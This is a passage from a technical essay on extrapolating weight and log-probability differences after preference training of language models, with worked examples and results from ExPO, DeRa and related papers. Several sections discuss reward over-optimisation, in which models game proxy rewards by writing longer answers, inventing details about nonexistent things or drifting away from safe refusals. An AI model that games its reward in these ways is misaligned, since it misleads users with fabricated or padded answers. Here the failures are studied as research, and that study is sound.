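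Some of the smooth behaviour under scaling also follows from the linearization, because doubling a tangent-space difference exactly doubles its effect on the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities. The margin is not exactly linear in the logits, so the convexity result for linearized margins doesn't strictly apply to this method. The results also don't show that adding a tangent-space difference to an ordinary network's weights would work as well. Erdogan tested only one small model and two preferences, and training took about 3.5 hours per preference instead of 2.5.

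## The same difference seen in output probabilities

Extrapolating the weights of the linearized DPO model multiplies every margin by $1+\alpha$. We can do something similar to a real model by scaling the change in its output probabilities instead of the change in its weights. If the model was trained to the optimum with a KL penalty, the change in its output probabilities points exactly along the gradient of the reward.

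### Where the assumption is exact

The optimum of the KL-regularised objective, $\pi_\beta$, is again the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, then divided by a constant $Z_\beta(x)$ for each prompt. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that no other model does as well. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\pi_\beta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)=\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log Z_\beta(x).$$

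The average reward on a prompt is $\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)\,r(x,y)$, and its derivative with respect to the probability of $y$ is $r(x,y)$. So the change in log-probability is this gradient divided by $\beta$, minus a constant for each prompt. Unlike the gradient in weight space, this gradient is the same for every model $\pi$.

If we multiply the change by $1+\alpha$, add it to the reference model's log-probabilities and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, we get

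$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\left(\frac{\pi_\beta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{1+\alpha}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{(1+\alpha)r/\beta}.$$

This is the optimum for the same reward with a weaker penalty, $\beta/(1+\alpha)$.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 0.5 under the reference model. The preferred answer's reward is higher by 1, and $\beta=1$. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by $e$, about 2.72, and raises its probability to 0.73. Extrapolating with $\alpha=1$ multiplies the odds by $e$ again and raises the probability to 0.88, the same as training to the optimum with $\beta=0.5$. The KL divergence from the reference model triples, from 0.11 to 0.33.

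The average reward can't fall along this path, because its derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is the variance of the reward divided by $\beta$, but it rises more and more slowly. In the example, training adds 0.23 to the average reward and extrapolation adds only 0.15. At $\alpha=0.5$ the gain is 75% of what it would be if the slope were constant, which is within the 44 to 83% range that Zheng and colleagues measured for weight extrapolation. Their shortfall therefore isn't evidence that the direction was wrong.

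### Scaling one token at a time

Rescaling the probabilities exactly would require a sum over every possible answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, apply the formula to each next token instead. Their method, DeRa, runs both models and combines their logits as

$$h_1+\alpha\,(h_1-h_0),$$

then converts the result into probabilities and samples a token. This is the ExPO formula with logits in place of weights. It needs no training, but doubles the time and memory required to generate text.

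DeRa only approximates the optimum because it rescales the probabilities after every token, not once over whole answers. For example, suppose an answer starts with A or B. A has one continuation, while B has a good one and a bad one:

| Answer | Reference model | Trained model | Exact extrapolation, α = 1 | Token by token, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| B, good ending | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
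| B, bad ending | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Training left both possible first tokens at 50%, because B's good and bad endings cancelled out. Token-by-token scaling therefore has no change to amplify at that position. But under a weaker penalty, the model avoids the bad ending more reliably, so B becomes a better first token, and the exact optimum starts with B 62% of the time.

The same problem arises when researchers sharpen a single model's distribution by raising its probabilities to a power. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that sharpening token by token matches sharpening over whole answers only if the per-token scaling constants multiply to the same number for every answer. In the table, the product is 1 for A and 1.64 for both answers that start with B. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the missing factor as a correction for future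 tokens, which disappears at the last token. Computing this correction requires information about what follows each candidate token, as *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) points out, so there is no exact shortcut that takes little computation.

Liu and colleagues checked the approximation against retrained models. They trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with $\beta=0.1$, applied DeRa with $\alpha$ up to 9, and retrained the model with the penalty matching each $\alpha$. A larger model, PaLM 2, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. The win rates of DeRa and the retrained models generally agreed, even for positive $\alpha$, and both showed that the original penalty had been too strong. They also measured how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token, and on this measure the gap between DeRa and retraining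 widened as $\alpha$ grew.

How much extrapolation helps depends on the model, and an $\alpha$ that suits one model may be too large for another. Liu and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained with DPO, scored close to its best on the MT-Bench chat benchmark without extrapolation. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) applied DeRa with $\alpha=1$ to four other DPO models and measured win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The win rate rose from 45.5% to 58.0% for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and from 26.2% to 36.3% for a Llama model with 8 billion. A Llama model with 3 billion weights improved on Arena-Hard but got worse on MT-Bench, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion got worse on both.

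### Moving the change to a larger model

Log-probabilities also make it possible to transfer a change between models of different sizes, as long as they use the same tokens. Weight differences can't do this, because the two lists of weights have different lengths. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, compute

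$$\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\mathrm{large}}+\big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}^{\mathrm{small}}-\log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\mathrm{small}}\big)$$

for each next token. If the small model's log-ratio measures the reward, this emulates fine-tuning the large model on the same reward, again with the per-token approximation.

The researchers combined fine-tuned models of 7 billion weights with base models of 65 to 180 billion. Averaged over three model families and two sets of questions, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factuality between the small fine-tuned model and a large one. It improved helpfulness less. GPT-4 scored the answers. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, but when the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, they found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

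Later methods train the larger model on the log-ratio, so that it can run alone afterwards. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) trains it until its change in log-probability, multiplied by a coefficient $\gamma$, matches the small model's. With $\gamma=0.5$, the target is therefore twice the small model's change, like extrapolating with $\alpha=1$. DPO had raised the Arena-Hard win rate of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2 model only from 2.4% to 4.0%. Transferring that change to the 7-billion-weight version raised its win rate from 39.7% to 49.6%, whereas DPO applied directly to the larger model left it at 39.3%. Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the larger model gains so much more.

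The log-ratio is also more useful than the small model's answers when the larger model is already better. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, started with a 7-billion-weight model that solved 56.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Imitating a 1.5-billion-weight model that RLVR had raised to 51.3% lowered the larger model's score to about 50%, while using the small model's log-ratio as a reward raised it to 63.1%. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, found a similar contrast with an 8-billion-weight student. Its average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.0% to 46.5% when it imitated a 4-billion-weight RLVR model that scored 48.8%, and to 51.8% when it learned from the log-ratio added to its own base model.

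These results are good evidence that a log-ratio contains a reusable training signal, but they don't show how strong the signal is. Feng and colleagues note that two checkpoints determine only $r/\beta$, so a large reward with a strong penalty looks the same as a small reward with a weak one. They therefore adjust the student's own penalty during training.

Log-ratios are also unreliable for rare tokens. Suppose training raises a token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand. That rise may be only noise, but extrapolating with $\alpha=1$ raises the probability further, to about one in a hundred, and $\alpha=2$ can make the token about as probable as the most likely one. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) handles such "junk" tokens by multiplying each log-ratio by the average of the token's two probabilities. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring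 the adjustment for unlikely tokens. Factual errors per prompt fell slightly at the mildest setting, from 0.300 to 0.289, but rose to about 0.35 at stricter ones.

### When weight extrapolation gives the same result

Weight extrapolation matches a weaker KL penalty only if training has reached the optimum and the log-probabilities are close to linear in the weights along the line of extrapolation.

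The first condition is easy to misunderstand because every fine-tuned model is the optimum for some reward. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this implicit reward is $\beta$ times the model's change in log-probability. Extrapolating the output probabilities always gives the optimum for the implicit reward under a weaker penalty, but the implicit reward matches the one used in training only if the run converged.

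Suppose training in the two-answer example stops early, when the preferred answer has a probability of 0.62. The implicit reward gap is then 0.5 instead of 1, and extrapolating with $\alpha=1$ gives a probability of 0.73, the optimum for the original penalty, which is what finishing the run would have produced. But if the model had already reached its optimum on other prompts, the same $\alpha$ would halve the penalty on those prompts, and the result would not be optimal for any single $\beta$. DPO on separable pairs has no finite optimum, so its implicit reward depends on when training stops.

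The second condition can't hold exactly for the log-probabilities themselves, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. In the original example, the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 0.38 during training and by only 0.19 during extrapolation. But the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities goes from 0 to 1 to 2. For any two answers $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, write $g(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)$. Matching the exact result requires

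$$g(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx g(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\big[g(\theta_1)-g(\theta_0)\big].$$

This must hold over the full distance from $\theta_0$ to the extrapolated model. Neither a high cosine similarity nor a positive slope at $\theta_1$ guarantees that it does.

If instead the logits for each token are linear in the weights, extrapolating the weights gives exactly the same model as DeRa, including its token-by-token error. In the example with A and B, the good ending would then have a probability of 0.49 rather than 0.61.

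We can test this by comparing the effect of combining two checkpoints' weights with that of combining their logits. Liu and colleagues did so for Zephyr-7B, with mixtures and with extrapolation up to $\alpha=1$, and report that combining weights performed worse. The logits therefore weren't linear enough for the two methods to be interchangeable. In RLVR, *Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports better mathematics scores from training towards extrapolated outputs than from extrapolating weights.

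### A weaker penalty needs the right reward

Even an exact copy of the optimum for a weaker penalty can be a worse model. For any property $q$ of an answer, such as its honesty, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the change in its average between the reference model and the optimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[q]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big(q,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

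Training improves $q$ if answers with more of it tend to get a higher exponentiated reward. The effect of a short extrapolation on $q$ depends on the covariance of $q$ with $r$ among the trained model's answers. That covariance can have the opposite sign to training's effect on $q$, because training makes some answers much more common.

Suppose a prompt has a poor answer with reward 0, a good one with reward 1, and a flawed one that the reward model mistakenly scores 3. Their reference probabilities are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Training with $\beta=1$ raises the probability of the good answer to 0.66 and that of the flawed one to 0.10. Extrapolating with $\alpha=1$ lowers the probability of the good answer to 0.44, below its reference value, and raises that of the flawed one to 0.49. The average reward still roughly doubles, from 0.95 to 1.93.

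Liu and colleagues produced this kind of failure deliberately. They rewarded a small summarisation model only for writing summaries of a certain length, which it could do by copying part of the article and stopping at the right point. As the penalty weakened, the length reward rose and PaLM 2 judged the summaries worse. This happened both with DeRa and with models retrained at the weaker penalties, so the reward caused the failure, not the extrapolation.

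## Experiments that extend preference training, and what they amplify

A checkpoint difference includes both wanted changes and side effects such as longer answers, and extrapolation amplifies both. Whether the model improves depends on the balance between them and on how much it could still improve after training.

The most direct experiments are the tests of ExPO by Zheng and colleagues. The 2024 version of their paper describes training on 20% of the preference data, while the later version describes training for 20% of the steps. These are equivalent here because the full run passes through the data once. The ExPO numbers below come from the April 2025 rewrite, which has the same abstract as the paper in the ACL proceedings.

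### Extrapolating shorter and longer runs

Zheng and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint of Zephyr-7B with DPO on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained separate models for 10, 20 and 40% of the full run's 478 steps, and used the released Zephyr DPO model as the fully trained model. For each model they tried several values of $\alpha$ and kept the one whose answers to 1,000 held-out prompts got the highest average score from a reward model.

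They then tested the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 Turbo tends to rate longer answers higher, so the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. The SFT model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7%.

| Share of training steps | Best α | Length-controlled win rate | After extrapolation | Raw win rate | After extrapolation |
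|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.0 | 10.4% | 16.3% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9% | 21.3% | 8.6% | 22.7% |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6% | 16.6% | 12.1% | 17.7% |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3% | 20.2% | 14.7% | 18.0% |

With extrapolation, the 20% run beat the full run by 4 points and slightly beat the extrapolated full run. Training it and searching for $\alpha$ took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 12 for full training. The best model lay beyond the end checkpoint by two and a half times the length of the DPO difference, which is strong evidence that an early difference can be an improvement direction over a long distance.

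The best $\alpha$ drops steeply as training gets longer, but much of the drop occurs because $\alpha$ multiplies a longer weight difference. If every training step had moved the weights equally far in the same direction, the best models would be 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3 times as far from the starting weights as the full run's final weights are. These distances vary by a factor of about two, while the values of $\alpha$ vary by a factor of 27.

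Reward can fall abruptly once $\alpha$ passes its best value. Under the second-order approximation, reward that peaks at some $\alpha$ returns to its starting level at twice that value. In the 40% run, reward peaked at $\alpha=0.5$ but was already lower at 0.6 than without extrapolation. The approximation is therefore a poor guide to how far one can safely extrapolate, even where it predicts the peak fairly well. Models pushed too far produced gibberish or never finished their answers. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in RLVR, too, moderate weight extrapolation raised AIME 2024 scores and larger steps lowered them.

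### Twelve released models

Zheng and colleagues also extrapolated twelve finished models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. Five had been trained with ordinary DPO, two with iterative DPO (several rounds, each with new comparisons) and five with RLHF. They tried only values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5, again choosing by reward score.

All twelve models improved. The length-controlled win rate rose by 4.5 points for the largest Tülu 2 model, from 21.2% to 25.7%, and by 4.4 points for the InternLM2 model with 7 billion weights. The average gain was 2.1 points, and three models gained less than 1 point. Scores on MT-Bench, which run from 1 to 10, rose by 0.02 to 0.37.

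With 805 instructions, a win rate near 20% has a sampling error of up to about 1.4 points, so any one of the smallest gains could be noise. But all twelve models improved, which would happen only about once in 4,000 tries if each were as likely to get worse as better. The result is also more convincing because the judge in the final test was not the reward model used to choose $\alpha$. For seven of the twelve models, the best $\alpha$ was 0.5, the highest value tried, so a larger value might have helped them more.

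The raw win rate rose by 4.4 points on average, but about half of that gain disappears in the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for longer answers.

Extrapolation also tends to amplify the drops in test scores caused by preference training. In the Zephyr experiments, DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and lowered them on GSM8K, a set of math problems. Extrapolation raised the TruthfulQA scores further and lowered the GSM8K scores further. For the twelve released models, the additional drops on such tests were usually smaller.

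The method also works with preference losses other than DPO. Zheng and colleagues applied it to models trained with seven other losses, using both Mistral and Llama 3 as starting points for each. The reward score rose for 13 of the 14 models, by 0.02 to 0.71. This evidence is weaker than the AlpacaEval results because they used the same reward model and prompts to choose $\alpha$ and to measure the gain. Both IPO models improved, even though IPO's loss rises once every pair has passed its target margin. Either the pairs had not reached their targets, or the reward was still rising where the loss was not falling.

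All of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published a replication of the twelve-model comparison on newer ones.

### Where extrapolation failed

Zheng and colleagues tried extrapolating from a pretrained model through its SFT version, but this usually gave no improvement. Some of the resulting models could hardly produce the token that ends an answer. This extrapolation most obviously violates the assumption that the step is small, since SFT moves the weights much further than DPO does. There may also have been little left to gain, because a model that already ends its answers correctly doesn't benefit from a stronger tendency to end them.

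Storm-7B, which had been trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, collapsed at $\alpha=0.1$. The researchers suspect it had overfitted to the reward model used in its training. That would break the assumption that the training objective matches the desired one, but over-optimisation usually makes answers worse gradually, so the sudden collapse also suggests strong curvature just past the final checkpoint. Iterative DPO alone can't be the cause, since the two other models trained this way gained 1.8 and 2.4 points.

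A third failure came from training on the same 20% of the data for three epochs. The model's reward score was 4.37 after one epoch, 4.93 after two and 4.47 after three, so training had gone past the peak. These scores suggest that the method failed because reward was probably no longer rising at $\theta_1$, as the method assumes. This is a simpler explanation than the one Zheng and colleagues give, which is that the difference had become too large for the first-order formula.

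### Longer answers

In the UltraFeedback training data, preferred answers average 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. A model can therefore lower its DPO loss partly by writing longer answers. After 20% of training, the Zephyr model's answers averaged 294 tokens, and extrapolation by 2.5 nearly doubled that to 567.

To test whether length bias spoils the direction, Zheng and colleagues sorted the training pairs so that the model first saw those in which the preferred answer was longest relative to the rejected one. The rewards and lengths below are for the 1,000 held-out prompts:

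| Training data | Reward | Tokens | Best α | Reward after extrapolation | Tokens after extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 3.59 | 262 | 8.0 | 5.82 | 541 |
| 10%, length-biased | 4.62 | 770 | 0.2 | 4.69 | 810 |
| 20%, random | 4.37 | 294 | 2.5 | 6.08 | 567 |
| 20%, length-biased | 5.05 | 748 | 0.4 | 5.11 | 875 |
| 40%, random | 5.30 | 407 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 594 |
| 40%, length-biased | 4.90 | 671 | none helped | – | – |

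After both 10% and 20% of training, the biased model scored higher than the ordinary one but gained almost nothing from extrapolation. So a better end checkpoint can give a worse direction for extrapolation. The biased models also had less room to improve by writing longer answers, because their answers were already about 750 tokens long.

More training on the same data had a similar effect. With the usual 20% run, extrapolation raised the reward to 6.08. It reached only 5.06 after two epochs, and 5.54 and 5.52 after training at two and four times the usual learning rate, respectively. If these changes had only moved the weights further along the same line, the best extrapolated model would have been the same each time, so the direction must have changed for the worse. In the quadratic example with curvatures 10 and 1, by contrast, training longer before the best extrapolation always gave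 a lower loss.

Zheng and colleagues blame length bias for these results too, noting that the models' answers were longer before extrapolation. This explanation is plausible but less certain, because the answers averaged only 338 to 374 tokens and the successful extrapolated model's answers were much longer. Overfitting to other features of the data could also have caused the results.

The optimizer also had a large effect on how much extrapolation helped. AdaGrad learned slowest, reaching a reward of only 3.42, but extrapolating its fine-tuning delta by 15 times its length raised the reward to 6.25. RMSprop reached 4.88 in training and only 5.08 after extrapolation. The final checkpoint's score alone is therefore not enough to choose training settings for a model that will be extrapolated.

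### Wanted changes, side effects and noise

These results are easier to understand if we split the difference into three parts:

$$\Delta\theta=u+s+z.$$

Here $u$ is the wanted part, which improves what people care about. The spurious part, $s$, raises the trained objective through features such as length but leaves $\Omega$ unchanged or lowers it. The noise, $z$, comes from the random choice of minibatches. The split depends on $\Omega$, since someone who wants long answers would count extra length as part of $u$.

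Extrapolation multiplies all three by $t=1+\alpha$, but their effects grow at different rates. Write $g$ for the gradient of $\Omega$ at $\theta_0$ and $M$ for minus its Hessian there. If we ignore interactions between the parts, then to second order

$$\Omega(\theta_0+t\Delta\theta)-\Omega(\theta_0)\approx t\,(g\cdot u+g\cdot s)-\frac{t^2}{2}\big(u^\top Mu+s^\top Ms+z^\top Mz\big).$$

To first order, the noise leaves $\Omega$ unchanged on average, because random errors point uphill as often as downhill. To second order, it lowers $\Omega$ wherever $\Omega$ curves downwards. At $\alpha=1$, the linear gain from the wanted part doubles, while the quadratic loss from the noise quadruples.

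Suppose the wanted part contributes $6t-t^2$ to both objectives and the noise costs both $t^2$. The spurious part adds $2t$ to the trained objective and takes $2t$ from $\Omega$:

| | End checkpoint | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted part | 5 | 6.75 | 8 |
| Noise | −1 | −2.25 | −4 |
| Spurious part, effect on trained objective | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spurious part, effect on Ω | −2 | −3 | −4 |
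| **Trained objective** | **6** | **7.5** | **8** |
| **Ω** | **2** | **1.5** | **0** |

Training improved both objectives, and extrapolation keeps improving the trained one up to $\alpha=1$. But $\Omega$ peaks at $\alpha=0$, and by $\alpha=1$ its entire gain from training is gone. The best $\alpha$ for $\Omega$ would be 1 without the noise, or 0.5 without the spurious part.

The mixture also depends on when training stops. Very short runs give noisy differences because they average over few minibatches. In longer runs, the wanted part levels off, while the spurious part may keep growing. A medium-length run would then be the best to extrapolate. The success of the 20% run fits this, but the 40% run fits less well, because after extrapolation it had a lower length-controlled win rate than the full run.

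### When reward rises without quality

Reinforcement learning against an imperfect reward model shows how the spurious part can come to dominate. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rises and then falls along a curve whose shape depends on the optimisation method and whose coefficients change smoothly with the reward model's size. Weight extrapolation isn't one of the two methods they studied, so we can't use their formula to decide where to stop extrapolating.

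*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain in a proxy reward has no corresponding gain in quality. Across three model families, this share was between 41 and 66%, while the gold reward levelled off. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they understate the share once the gold reward is flat, when nearly all further gain in proxy reward is spurious.

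What the models learned depended on the reward model. One rewarded confident, specific statements, and models trained on it invented details in response to 97 to 100% of questions about things that don't exist. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and models trained on it avoided answering 67 to 98% of factual questions. Wang and colleagues had matched the reward models for accuracy, so no one could have predicted from accuracy alone which fault a checkpoint difference would amplify.

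The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on how common the overrated outputs are at the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a small example where every probability can be computed exactly. The starting model has a true reward of 0.31. If the proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, optimisation raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40 as those outputs become common. If the proxy overrates an output that is already common, the true reward falls from the beginning. Comparing the two checkpoints can reveal an error on common outputs, because the end checkpoint is worse, but an error on rare outputs can stay hidden until extrapolation makes them common.

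*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of errors in the reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by 0.3, this error multiplies the answer's odds by 20 when the model is trained to the optimum. Extrapolating the output probabilities by 0.5 raises that factor to 90.

The same rise and fall occurs with DPO. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that adjusting the KL penalty for each preference pair gives better peak performance than DPO. Extrapolation can't do this because it applies a single $\alpha$ to every prompt.

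Over-optimisation can set in quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy trained to predict only an expert model's numerical scores was over-optimised within 200 steps of reinforcement learning in every round. Updating the proxy between rounds restored its agreement with the expert, but the next round over-optimised it again. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was much more resistant to over-optimisation.

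The same work suggests checking, before any training, whether the proxy's and the expert's scores are positively correlated on the model's answers. If they are, then under simplifying assumptions, training against the proxy improves the expert's score. For extrapolation, the answers should come from the end checkpoint, since the correlation may have been positive at the start and disappeared later. The correlation should also be computed among answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, the proxy and the expert could seem to agree only because both give higher scores to easy prompts.

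### When preferred answers become less likely

Reward over-optimisation starts from a faulty reward, but DPO can go wrong even when the preferences are correct, because it can make both answers in a pair less likely. Other answers must then become more likely, and the pair doesn't determine which ones.

Suppose training changes the probabilities of three answers to a prompt as follows, and we then extrapolate the output probabilities with $\alpha=1$:

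| Answer | Before training | After training | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Not in the data | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.92 |

The preferred answer goes from half as likely as the rejected one to 1.25 times as likely, and then to about 3 times as likely. The DPO loss on this pair falls throughout, but the model now almost always gives an answer that was not part of any comparison.

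*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement and traces the harmful cases to pairs whose two answers are too similar. It measures similarity with the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors from which it computes the next token. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the positions in the preferred and rejected answers, the score is

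$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the kernel calculation for a single DPO step, so a positive score suggests the preferred answer will become less likely.

In the worst cases, probability moved to answers with the opposite meaning, so training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could make it less safe. Removing the preference pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the problem. This suggests that the data was the cause, and that filtering it can produce a cleaner fine-tuning delta to extrapolate.

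However, a fall in the preferred answers' probability isn't always a warning sign. Suppose the preferred answers are typical of what the reference model already writes. The average change in their log-probability is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta\big),$$

which is negative whenever training changes the model at all. The probability may have gone to better answers than either of those in the data. We can't tell from the log-probabilities of the training pairs, so the only way to find out is to sample from the model and read what it writes.

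### Extrapolating between two separately trained models

The closest recent experiment to ExPO uses two models trained separately from the same SFT checkpoint. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7 and 32 billion weights to solve programming problems. A loose reward accepted any program that passed small tests, even a slow one. A strict reward also required programs to pass large tests within the time and memory limits.

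The strict and loose models were trained on the same problems, so taking the difference between them should largely cancel the changes they share and leave mainly the effect of the stricter tests. This difference doesn't run from a worse checkpoint to a better one, so overall quality may not rise along it, and on hard problems it didn't. The strict model exceeded the limits less often but gave more wrong answers, and both models solved about the same share of problems.

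Extrapolation continued this trade-off. For the 32-billion-weight model with tool access, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues could go past either end by half the distance between the two models with little change in the share of problems solved. Past the strict end, programs exceeded the limits even less often but gave wrong answers even more often. At extreme values, the model ran out of tokens before finishing its answers. The smaller model had a narrower safe range.

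Moving past the strict model by the full distance also made correct programs faster, by an average factor of 1.14 on the 141 problems both models solved. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, the factor was 1.30. So the direction was good for speed and about neutral for the number of problems solved.

Many individual problems also switched between solved and unsolved while the overall solve rate stayed constant. Of the hard problems, 24% were solved at every coefficient along the line, 29% at none, and 47% at only some. Extrapolation can therefore change which users get a correct answer without changing the benchmark average.

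These experiments suggest a way to deal with the spurious part of a difference. If developers can deliberately train a model to show more of an unwanted behaviour, its difference from a similarly trained model isolates that behaviour, and they can then move the model in the opposite direction. This requires a reward that strengthens the behaviour without changing anything else. Test size in programming provides such a reward, but one for honesty would be much harder to construct.

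### Adding the difference to another model

Transferring a difference to another base model tests whether it works away from its own starting point. The transfer from Llama 3.0 to 3.1 mixed SFT with preference training, but other results from Lin and colleagues let us separate them. They took Tülu 3, a series of models that the Allen Institute had built on Llama 3.1 8B, and subtracted the Llama 3.1 base weights from its SFT and DPO checkpoints. They then added each difference to the Llama 3.0 base. The two resulting models differ by exactly the DPO checkpoint minus the SFT checkpoint, which is the preference-training difference:

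| Test | Llama 3.1: after SFT | Llama 3.1: after DPO | Llama 3.0: SFT difference added | Llama 3.0: DPO difference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.1 | 71.8 | 81.1 |
| MATH | 31.6 | 42.4 | 26.3 | 38.1 |
| IFEval | 72.0 | 81.7 | 69.1 | 82.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.1 | 68.4 | 63.5 | 67.5 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 31.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 | 31.9 |

On four of the five tests, the preference difference helped at least as much on Llama 3.0 as it had on Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that its direction isn't tied to one exact set of weights, but only indirect evidence about gradients, because the transfer adds the whole difference at once and doesn't measure the slope at either end. The tests also measure skills and instruction-following more than the broader qualities people want from alignment.

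How much transfers depends on what the other model can already do. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 7B, adding differences from the finished models to earlier pretraining checkpoints. On the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage, the preference difference raised the IFEval score by 16.6 points, compared with 5.5 in the finished model. It raised the MATH score by only 0.9 points, compared with 6.1. That checkpoint had not yet gone through the later stage, which has more mathematical data. The preference difference had almost no effect on a checkpoint that still scored at chance level on MMLU.

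When the instruction-tuning difference was transferred between Llama versions, mathematical ability mostly transferred with it. Adding the Llama 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base model raised its MATH score from 17.3 to 44.7, far above the 28.8 of Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct. Adding the 3.0 difference to the 3.1 base model produced a model that did only about as well as Llama 3.0 Instruct. The difference seems to carry specific skills as well as a general tendency to be helpful.

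A difference can also be redundant. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on Turkish and added the resulting weight difference to Llama 3.1 Instruct, which raised its score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7 to 43.2. The same procedure for Sinhala lowered the score from 33.0 to 32.3. Llama 3.1 was already better at Sinhala than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, so the difference had little to add.

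In the controlled OLMo 2 experiments on mathematics, transfer worked best between checkpoints that Lin and colleagues call linearly connected, meaning that performance stays high along the straight line between them. The three checkpoints from the first pretraining stage formed one group, and the two from the second stage formed another. When the fine-tuning difference from the earliest checkpoint was added to the first checkpoint in the second group, that checkpoint's GSM8K score fell from 64.5 to 27.5.

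Even a harmful transfer could be useful if training continued. Adding the earliest checkpoint's difference to the final checkpoint and then fine-tuning it further gave a score of 78.6 on GSM8K, compared with 75.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. Part of this advantage may come from using the data twice, first to produce the difference and then to fine-tune after the transfer. But the recovery resembles the quadratic example, in which a few more steps removed the overshoot.

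## Straight weight paths in reinforcement learning

If every step of gradient descent points the same way, the checkpoint difference matches the gradient's direction throughout the run. This is the best case for extrapolation. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report that weights follow a nearly straight path in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and some use the early part of a run to forecast later checkpoints.

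These papers measure straightness by fitting a line to some quantity, such as a single weight, as it changes during training. R² is the share of the quantity's variance that the line explains, so a perfectly steady change has an R² of 1. R² can be fairly high even when the change is not steady. A weight that follows a random walk with no drift has an average R² of about 0.44. A weight that follows $1-e^{-3t}$ slows by 95% as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, but its R² is still 0.88. Extrapolating its change by half would put it at 1.43, whereas training for half as long again would take it only to 0.99.

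### How straight the paths are

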